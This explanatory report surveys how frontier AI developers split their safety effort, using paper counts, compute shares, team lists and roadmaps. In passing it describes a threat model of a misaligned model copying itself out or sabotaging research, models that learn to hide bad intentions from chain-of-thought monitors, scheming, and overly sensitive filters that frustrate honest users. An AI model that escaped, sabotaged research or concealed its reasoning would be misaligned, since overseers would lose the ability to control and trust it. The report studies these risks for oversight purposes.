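# How frontier AI developers divide their safety work

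## What safety work at an AI developer consists of

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, this work includes very different jobs. Some employees study how a network's internal workings produce a false answer, while others review images of suspected child abuse or look for spies. A developer's safety portfolio is the way it divides its effort among such jobs. Portfolios differ between companies, and people often attribute the differences to the companies' beliefs. A common claim is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind favour long-term research on controlling advanced AI, while Meta favours policing content. That claim may or may not hold up, and it raises the more general question of what an outsider can learn from a company's mix of safety work about the dangers it takes seriously.

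Safety researchers use the term "threat model" for an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and how bad it would be. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review commissioned by the UK government, highlights threat modelling among its practices for managing risk, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. OpenAI outlined a threat model when it answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert grading of AI companies. In OpenAI's account, a model that is very good at cyberattacks, can work alone for long stretches and has a tendency to misbehave could plausibly copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage the research there, without an outside attacker. A company that finds this convincing will want to monitor its own AI agents, and OpenAI reported that it runs a monitoring system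 over the coding agents its staff use. A company more worried about fraud or about lonely teenagers would build different safeguards.

### Five kinds of work

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes safety measures for four of the stages a model passes through. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training, its developers shape those patterns into helpful answers. They then evaluate the model before release and monitor it afterward.

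Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, applies mostly to post-training. Interpretability, a closely related field, explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes one branch of it as aiming to convert model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, into concepts a person can understand. Some of this work leads to tests of finished models. For example, before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and found slightly more misaligned conduct overall than in one of its Opus models. The work benefits anyone who would be harmed if a model acted against its developer's intentions, including the developer. Much of the research concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

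Dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do if misused, regardless of its own tendencies. Most of it happens between training and release. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns on its own, using a "helpful-only" variant that lacked the usual training to refuse. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company still classed the result as inconclusive, because the test appeared saturated (scores were too high to distinguish between models) and the campaign's targets were simulated people. These evaluations are meant to benefit the public, including people who never use the product, but they do so only indirectly, by informing decisions about whether a model needs further safeguards.

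Misuse safeguards work after release, when a user asks for something harmful. The clearest example is a pair of Anthropic products, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, they are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or answers and flag or block forbidden content. When a request to the earlier Fable 5 set off a safeguard, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no such fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but calls the filters for cybersecurity and biology quite sensitive and sometimes frustrating. In a revision of the Fable 5 system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, Anthropic described a similar fallback for certain requests about developing frontier language models. These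 safeguards protect people whom a user might harm, but they also give some honest users worse answers.

Trust and safety, often called content integrity on social platforms, deals with everyday product harms such as abuse, fraud, child exploitation and self-harm. It can begin as early as pre-training, when OpenAI filters child sexual abuse material out of the data, and it continues for as long as people use the product. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release in November 2026 of an image classifier that detects such material and is free to vetted organisations. ChatGPT also gained warnings that interrupt attempts to find abusive images, after which OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This work protects users,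 especially young ones, and the children in the images, who may never have used the product.

Security keeps outsiders and disloyal insiders away from a company's models and systems. It isn't limited to one stage of a model's life, since a spy may want the training methods before there is any model to steal. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI has since arrested. Security protects the company's property, but the public also has a stake in it, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its outer safeguards; for example, a thief who took the weights behind Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1.

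### Where the borders blur

Developers' documents treat these kinds of work separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, has different parts for AI research and development, alignment risk, cyber capabilities and safeguards. But a single technique can belong to several of these categories or to none.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that there is no clear boundary between research on safety and research on capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that such judges would call helpful. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique for getting human preferences into a machine. It also made chatbots more useful, which gave every developer a commercial reason to adopt it.

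The method can therefore be classified in different ways, and the choice affects what a company's safety work appears to consist of. Delaney and colleagues count work on better human feedback as research into safe AI development because, as models grow more capable, human judges will struggle to assess answers they do not fully understand. Some of the research tries to solve that problem in advance, for example by having two copies of an AI criticise each other's arguments before a human decides. The Future of Life Institute's survey form instead lists RLHF under "immediate product safety", which it separates from forward-looking research. A developer with a hundred people working on human feedback would appear devoted to alignment under the first scheme and to its product under the second.

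Companies' own labels are no more precise. On its *Safety* news page, OpenAI tags an October 2026 post about detecting misaligned models as "Security".

### Spending, staff, output and protection

Even when people agree on the categories, "how much" a company does in each can mean four things: the money and computing power it spends, the people it employs, the work it publishes or otherwise produces, and the protection that results. Each can change without the others changing.

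Anthropic has been unusually open about its use of computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how computing power is allocated. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It also pointed out that safety research does not usually consume computing power on the scale of frontier training, so the share is no direct measure of total effort, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, a large team that mostly reads transcripts and thinks would use very little computing power. The estimate also covers only one week at one company.

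Counting people avoids that problem, but few companies give numbers. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+" for a centre that works on classifiers and jailbreak prevention (stopping users from getting a model to break its rules). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

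Published research is much easier to count. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced between January 2022 and July 2024. Their method excludes unpublished research, which they call a potentially significant limitation. A company may hold back a result because it would help competitors, because it has implications for national security, or because writing a paper takes work. The omissions are probably not random. Interpretability findings are fairly harmless to publish, but attackers could learn what to try from some research on making models withstand attacks. A count of papers will therefore tend to overstate interpretability's share of safety research and understate the share of defensive work.

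Other kinds of output raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether 200 is many or few. The number also doesn't show whether any of the referrals prevented violence.

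The other three are meant to provide protection, which can hold steady while output falls. OpenAI estimated that its new classifier for abusive images would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America. Anyone who measured the company's effort by the number of flags would record a large drop, even though children would be about as safe as before and human reviewers would have fewer innocent pictures to look through.

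A company can also launch a safety feature that only partly works, so a list of launched features does not show how well users are protected. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which included notifying parents of dangerous chats. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it reviews, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were warranted. Some protections did work, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay,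 and the alerts may well work better for a teenager with a long history on the service than they did for new test accounts.

### The developers and the AI Safety Index

The safety work a developer can and must do depends partly on whether it runs a social platform and whether it releases open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Developer | Known for | Social platform | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
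| Anthropic | Claude | None | Closed |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | No major one | Leading models closed, some others open |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini; part of Google | YouTube, through Google | Gemini closed, smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta | Llama and Muse models | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Llama open, first Muse model closed |
| xAI | Grok | X, under common ownership | Some older Grok models open |
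| Microsoft | Copilot | LinkedIn | Small Phi models open |
| Mistral | France's leading developer | None | Many models open |
| DeepSeek | Chinese developer of the V and R models | None | Open |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen; part of a Chinese online-retail group | No major one | Many models open, some closed |
| Z.ai | Chinese developer of the GLM models | None | Mostly open |

A company with a social network needed content moderators long before it had a chatbot. A company that releases its model's weights can't stop people who download them from running the model without its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps its leading models behind its own service but also releases open-weight models, which its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes as a way to democratise access to powerful AI.

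The AI Safety Index compares all of these companies except Microsoft. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators within each domain as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades.

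The grades measure how good a company's practices are, not how it divides its effort. The grading design also reflects a view of which dangers matter. Existential safety, meaning readiness for extreme risks from future AI, counts for as much in the overall grade as all current harms together, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The Institute acknowledges that its reliance on benchmarks and documented incidents probably understates present harm, and that graders struggle to tell a secretive company from an idle one because companies control what they disclose. This problem is worst for security. Companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting model weights, and the Institute does not try to assess it, so a developer gets no credit for heavy spending that it doesn't disclose.

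## What published research shows about each developer's priorities

Since 2024, several people have counted the safety papers that AI developers publish, mostly to find out which companies do the most research on severe dangers. They rank the leading companies differently, largely because they counted different things.

### Research on extreme risks

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues published a count of research on building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. The count is now a historical record, but later counts drew on it. The team read through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched a public archive for papers with certain terms in the title and a first author from one of the three companies. They put each of the 80 papers they found into the category that fitted it best.

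| Subject | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency of AI systems to gather power | 3 |
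| Honesty | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Find safer alternatives to today's training methods | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build misbehaving models on purpose, in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
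| Control | Limit the damage that a misaligned model could do | 0 |

The total for human feedback is the easiest to dispute. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the category included almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. He was commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that introduced the count by the think tank IAPS. The objection matters because some people regard much of the work on human feedback as ordinary product development. Human feedback accounts for 31 of the 80 papers, or 39%. Without those papers, interpretability would lead, also with 39%, among the remaining 49.

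Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 out of 17, although their final list contains 19. The 17 may come from the original version of the study, which included only 61 papers because of a coding error. Conmy thought that even the corrected list missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research, and named three missing papers. One of the study's authors replied that those papers' titles lacked the search terms and that Google DeepMind's website did not link to them. The list did include Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", because Anthropic calls them papers on its website, while Google DeepMind had published what Conmy considered comparable work as blog posts. Adding the three missing papers would have narrowed Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind but not removed it.

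The search also partly explains the absence of papers on multi-agent safety. DeepMind had published "Melting Pot", a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues mention this work, but it did not meet their criteria.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the forum post, used part of their data for a more selective *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, which focuses on existential risk. The Future of Life Institute has since extended Stein-Perlman's collection to 31 May 2026 for its AI Safety Index and added entries for xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers. To be included, research must be "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse".

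| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the first three companies and the rest is large enough that it would remain even if many papers were miscounted. The order among the three is much less certain. Anthropic leads only because of its 2025 papers; over the other years in the table, Google DeepMind has 31 papers and Anthropic 26. Stein-Perlman's data also stop in July 2025, and the Institute's staff collected the rest, so some of the change between years could come from slight differences in how they counted.

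A zero in this table means the Institute found no publication that met its definition. Z.ai's jailbreak-prevention centre, for example, does safety work but has published none that meets that definition.

Stein-Perlman acknowledged that the choice of what to include in the original list was "somewhat inconsistent" and that the list mostly ignored papers companies wrote with outside researchers. Stein-Perlman also wanted safety researchers to score each paper for quality, but gave up because finding scorers seemed too hard.

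Leaving out joint papers makes a big difference to Google DeepMind's count in particular. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a newer count, covers the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and classed 2,328 of the papers as AI safety. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of these, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. But Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. On the others, its researchers were helping a university or some other organisation, often as mentors. Those papers are relevant to how the company's researchers spend their time, but they may not reflect what the company itself decides to pursue.

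Anthropic is first in the Index's table but last of the three here, partly because the conference count begins two years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic also publishes much of its research on its own websites and doesn't submit all of it to conferences. When another group of researchers used OpenAlex, a large open database of research papers, for their own count, it contained no Anthropic papers.

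### Everyday harms and the case of Meta

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) defines safety much more broadly than the Index or the conference count. The Index's list excludes papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce as if they were fact, and the conference count puts truthfulness and fairness in separate classes outside safety. The study includes all of these topics, along with research on what happens when AI products reach the public. Strauss, Moure and colleagues work at the AI Disclosures Project, which campaigns for outside access to data about AI products in use. IEEE Access published a version of the study (Strauss and colleagues, 2026).

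They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Besides Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies included Meta and Microsoft. A keyword search and then a language model reduced the collection to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. The model also sorted these papers into eight categories:

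- alignment
- testing and evaluation
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- the risks of products already in use, such as addictiveness or persuasion

Because many papers have authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this measure the companies produced the equivalent of 255 safety papers, about a sixth of their research on generative AI.

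Most of the companies' safety research was on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both areas were growing fast. Universities did nearly all the work on ethics and bias. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any other institution in the study, and was notable for its research on privacy and security. Anthropic ranks next among the companies in a chart in the working paper by Strauss and colleagues, followed by Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft's research included an account of what its staff learned by attacking a hundred generative AI products to find their weaknesses.

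Google DeepMind leads partly because the researchers combined all of Google with DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, left out Google Brain, Google's other AI research group, until it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

The finding that attracted the most attention was that companies rarely study the harms of products in use. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright, persuasion and a few other sensitive areas. They found such words in the equivalent of 67 company papers, or about 4%. Their own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), turns this into the claim that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs address only concerns that arise before a product reaches the market.

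The data do not support that version, because the 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety. Many of the 67 papers were not about safety; in the whole collection, for example, only 18% of the finance papers were. If the proportions for the whole collection also hold for the companies, roughly 30 of the 67 were about safety. That would be about an eighth of the companies' 255 safety papers, which is still small but about three times the share the summary implies. Searching for words is also a crude test, since plenty of research on deployed products could use none of the chosen terms, and a paper that mentions hospitals may have little to do with patients.

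This study comes closest to measuring content integrity, because its definition would include research on misinformation or on moderating what people post. It found only four papers on moderation and filtering. Two describe systems that review advertisements on Google, one covers moderation in open-source software projects, and one covers explanations that help people judge toxic posts.

The data from Strauss and colleagues probably undercount Meta's research of this kind. They collected papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI but not from Meta's, and they warn that this probably understates companies' influence. Their dataset includes the equivalent of only 64 Meta papers on generative AI in more than five years, the same as OpenAI and far below Microsoft's 369. Meta ran a large research laboratory that published openly for most of that time, so the low number looks like a gap in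 the data. They also required each paper to mention a term such as "language model" or "transformer", which could exclude research on finding networks of fake accounts or matching copies of an abusive image.

None of the counts measures Meta's work on content integrity, so they cannot confirm or refute the claim that Meta favours it. Delaney and colleagues left Meta out. The Index includes Meta but counts only research relevant to extreme risks, so papers on scams or bullying would not add to its total of nine. The Index does show that Meta publishes much less about extreme risks than Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which fits one half of the common claim.

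### Size, influence and unpublished work

A raw total also favours large companies. Stein-Perlman thought a smaller developer should get more credit for the same amount of research, but found the companies' sizes too hard to measure. Another way to allow for size is to calculate the share of a company's published work that concerns safety.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), also posted on LessWrong, estimates what share of three companies' published research is about safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index of publications. A language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, but Anthropic's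 had clearly fallen. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment findings on a separate blog, which the count did not cover. The author also raises the possibility that the share fell because Anthropic began to write more about its coding products. In that case, its safety research could still have grown, and the Index suggests that it did, since Anthropic's papers on extreme risks rose from 11 in 2024 to 20 in 2025.

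The three companies' figures aren't comparable with each other either. Entries in Google DeepMind's index are usually research papers, whereas OpenAI's blog posts are ones the company chose to show the general public. The author suspected that OpenAI was choosier about its posts than Anthropic. Google DeepMind also does a great deal of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share even if the team responsible for its main AI model is as concerned with safety as its rivals' teams are.

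Strauss and colleagues found that Google published the equivalent of 969 papers on generative AI between 2020 and March 2025, and Anthropic 62. For 2023 and 2024 together, the Index lists 24 extreme-risk papers from Google DeepMind and 18 from Anthropic. The periods and definitions differ, so dividing one number by the other would give false precision, but research on extreme risks was plainly a much larger part of what Anthropic published. This doesn't show that it was a larger part of the work Anthropic did. Companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, because competitors would use it. A company that keeps those methods secret and publishes its safety findings will look devoted to safety even if most of its work is on other things.

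Each of these counts also gives minor and major papers equal weight. Counting citations instead changes the order again. In the study by Strauss and colleagues, Google DeepMind published the most safety papers, but Anthropic's had the most citations, followed by OpenAI's and then Google DeepMind's. However, the study's data included only an earlier version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, with no citations. The paper has about 13,000, which would have put OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic. Because it is about learning from human feedback, its place in the ranking depends on the old dispute over whether such work counts as safety research.

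Publication counts also leave out research that companies do not release. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published work on generative AI declined across the field between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding back papers for competitive reasons. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also reports that safety researchers there said permission to publish had become harder to get. Google DeepMind's extreme-risk papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but the counts can't show whether the company did less of this research or did as much and released less of it.

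When these counts agree, it is partly because they contain the same papers. Stein-Perlman's list drew on data from Delaney and colleagues, the Index extends Stein-Perlman's list, and Strauss and colleagues reused the Delaney data on Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How the subjects have changed

The conference count covers the longest period of safety research. From 2020 to 2022 the largest subject was adversarial robustness (making models withstand inputs designed to fool them). Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and has 657 papers over the whole period, ahead of alignment training with 457. Tests for dangerous capabilities, research on scheming (a model pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate) and model monitoring grew from almost nothing.

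However, these trends mostly describe universities. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text could be checked had a link to any of the tracked safety organisations, companies or funders. The companies' research plans, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, are better evidence of their own direction since 2024. A plan shows what a company considers important but not how many people work on it.

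OpenAI has given more attention to whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, another model can flag it. This method could fail if training penalises bad intentions in the text, because the model might learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before. OpenAI therefore advises caution about training on the reasoning, and its system cards now include tests of how easily its models' reasoning can be monitored. It also told the Institute that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. OpenAI corrected the fault and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. Z.ai, which has no papers on the Index's list, endorsed the same caution in its survey answers and added that models should reason in ways people can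 understand.

Google DeepMind published a technical plan in April 2025 with two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to make the model behave well, and the second is to surround it with security measures that should prevent serious harm if the first fails. Before deploying a model, the company would make a structured argument that it is safe enough. It could argue that a weak model lacks the ability to do serious damage, or that the security measures would catch a stronger one if it tried. The second argument belongs to the field of control, in which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers up to July 2024. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would prioritise practical uses over fully reverse-engineering neural networks.

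Interpretability remained prominent at Anthropic, but with a more urgent purpose. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in 2025 that the company should have tools by 2027 that can reliably detect most problems in a model. That same year, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposed an approach to alignment that relies on constant testing and overlapping safety mechanisms, so that one mechanism might catch a failure in another.

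All three companies seem to have moved in a similar direction. Much of the research up to mid-2024 was aimed at training models better or understanding them in principle. The newer plans put more weight on catching a model that has turned out badly, perhaps while it is already in use. Some of the experts who graded companies for the Index doubt that this is enough. They questioned the reliance on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because, as one comment put it, "detection is not prevention".

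Little of this change is visible at the conferences. Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted there up to mid-2026, nine were about control and five were about model organisms of misalignment. Both subjects appear much more often in preprints and on company blogs, including Anthropic's alignment blog, so a count of conference papers alone will tend to miss the subjects the companies have turned to most recently.

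## What developers disclose about safety staff, teams and computing power

Staff numbers and computing power reflect a company's safety effort more closely than its papers do, because they include work the company never publishes. Developers disclose very little about either. The available figures come from different companies and cover different things, and most have no second figure to compare them with.

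### Anthropic's week in July

Computing power used for one job is usually unavailable for another, so how a developer divides it is good evidence of the developer's priorities. It is also easier to check than most such evidence. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (R&D). The company published its estimate on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Its main purpose was to let outsiders follow the pace of AI development, not to compare safety programmes.

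Anthropic said it used about 6% of its R&D computing power for safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July. According to IT之家, the company called this figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers.

Both omissions limit what the 6% shows about Anthropic's safety portfolio. A training method that made Claude both more honest and more useful would presumably add nothing to the figure, however much its inventors cared about honesty. The classifiers that check customers' requests are among the company's main safeguards against misuse, and they have to run for as long as customers use the product. Because the 6% is a figure for research, it gives almost no indication of how much computing power goes into stopping misuse. Adding the classifiers would also require a different total, since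 they use computing power that counts towards serving customers, not R&D.

Anthropic also reported that about 12% of the computing power used for R&D that AI carries out went to safety research. This share is higher than its first figure, possibly because the narrower total leaves out large training runs, which use a lot of computing power without an AI agent doing the research.

A single week is weak evidence because the amount of computing power used for safety research, or for R&D as a whole, can change quickly. If safety research uses six units every week and all R&D uses 100, a large training run that raises the total to 150 would cut safety's share from 6% to 4%, even though safety research still uses six units. A burst of testing before a release could raise the share just as quickly. Anthropic also chose the week and made the estimate itself. It calls its measurements prototypes and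 accepts that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent checks.

Outside evaluators may carry out some of those checks. Anthropic plans to bring them in from several organisations, give them about as much access as its internal risk assessors have, and let them monitor figures like this one. It also expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down. Repeated measurements would show whether the share is rising or falling, but without a comparable figure from another frontier developer, nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low.

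### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, would lead the team.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, when every leading developer was trying to get much more. If OpenAI's capacity had grown tenfold by the end of the four years, the full amount pledged would have been 2% of the new total.

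The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other teams. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that it never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. His sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the team, were anonymous, but their account fits Leike's. OpenAI gave no method for measuring the share and no date for reporting on it in the original announcement, so outsiders had little other evidence.

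Anthropic's and OpenAI's percentages measure different things, so although Anthropic's is less than a third of OpenAI's, the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic estimated the computing power that all its safety research used during one week, as a share of R&D. OpenAI promised one team a share of a fixed stock of computing power, to be used over four years. Anthropic's figure is more informative because it describes computing power that safety researchers actually used.

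### Teams and headcounts

OpenAI still does alignment research. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their technical safety research teams for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, OpenAI named several teams and projects.

| Developer | Teams and projects named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness; dangerous-capability evaluations; alignment evaluations; mechanistic interpretability; chain-of-thought interpretability; automating alignment; safety oversight and control; faithfulness and anti-scheming | Not given |
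| Anthropic | Alignment science; interpretability; frontier red team; safeguards; "and more" | Not given |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | Not given |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| Google DeepMind | Left blank | Left blank |

OpenAI calls its work on severe risks "preparedness", and Meta uses the same word. A red team attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, but Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has the broader job of analysing what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. "Faithfulness" concerns whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning that produced its answer.

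Six of OpenAI's eight entries concern alignment or interpretability, but this probably reflects the survey question more than the balance of OpenAI's safety work. The question covered only technical safety research and gave examples such as interpretability, control and alignment evaluations, so OpenAI had no reason to mention the people who look for child abuse or fraud, and Meta had no reason to mention its content moderators. OpenAI also described its list as "subteams and projects", so the number of people behind each entry could vary widely.

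In its short answer, Meta names a team with "alignment" in its title, which is some evidence against the simplest form of the common claim, that the company polices content and ignores alignment. However, that team also handles preparedness and red teaming, while OpenAI and Anthropic list separate groups for such jobs. Meta may have fewer specialists, or whoever filled in the form may just have given less detail.

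Z.ai's two staff figures are hard to compare because they cover different teams. In the Index's December 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute recorded 20 to 30 technical staff across three Z.ai teams, working on evaluation, safety and post-training. Six months later Z.ai answered "10+", which covers only its Safety Center and has no upper limit. The apparent drop of half or more may therefore not be a cut in safety staff. The earlier figure may also include many post-training staff who spend most of their time making the model more useful. Z.ai's description of the work changed more clearly. In December it preferred not to describe its teams' mission, and in 2026 it put the whole centre under immediate product safety, with no forward-looking research.

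Google DeepMind left the question blank both times, but it does have safety researchers, since the Index credits it with 40 papers on extreme risks. There is less evidence about xAI, which left the question blank in December and did not return the 2026 survey. The Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI's lack of papers on the Index's list also suggests that it has no such team, but a company that did safety work without disclosing it would also have no survey answers and no listed papers.

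Elsewhere, on a page about risks that range from surveillance and cyberattacks to disrupted labour markets, Anthropic says that hundreds of its people work on safeguarding. That is far more than Z.ai's ten or more, but the two figures probably cover different jobs. Z.ai counted technical staff in one centre, while Anthropic's figure could include engineers, investigators and policy staff.

A company's count of safety staff can change with its definition of safety work, even if nobody is hired or moved. In March 2026 Anthropic set up the Anthropic Institute to study the social, economic and legal problems that powerful AI could cause. *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (Waters, 2026) described it as a new unit that would draw on research from across the company. Anthropic announced at the same time that the economist Anton Korinek would join its Economic Research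 team and that it would expand its public policy staff. A count of safety staff that included research on jobs would show growth, while one limited to research on controlling models would show no change.

OpenAI's reorganisation is harder to see in its survey answers. In both December 2025 and 2026, it named Johannes Heidecke as the leader for safety systems and Mia Glaese as the leader for alignment. It also listed almost the same projects, with Preparedness as the only addition. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, to lead its work on AI resilience. That work, which includes funding outside safety research, would not appear in a count of the company's own safety staff.

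Headcounts will also become less informative as AI takes over more of the work. Anthropic runs a system that reviews its AI agents' actions and, according to IT之家, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Counting those reviewers would make the operation look very small, but a figure for the computing power it uses might show that it is larger.

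### Anthropic's plans and its money

Anthropic also publishes some of its highest-priority safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, with target dates and a log of changes. These are the goals as of 19 October 2026, sorted by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Goal | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Fix weak points across many internal systems, now including data-centre buildings | 1 July 2027 |
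| Misuse safeguards | Investigate suspected attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| Security and alignment | Keep central records of all critical AI development in the company and have AI search them for trouble | 1 January 2027 |
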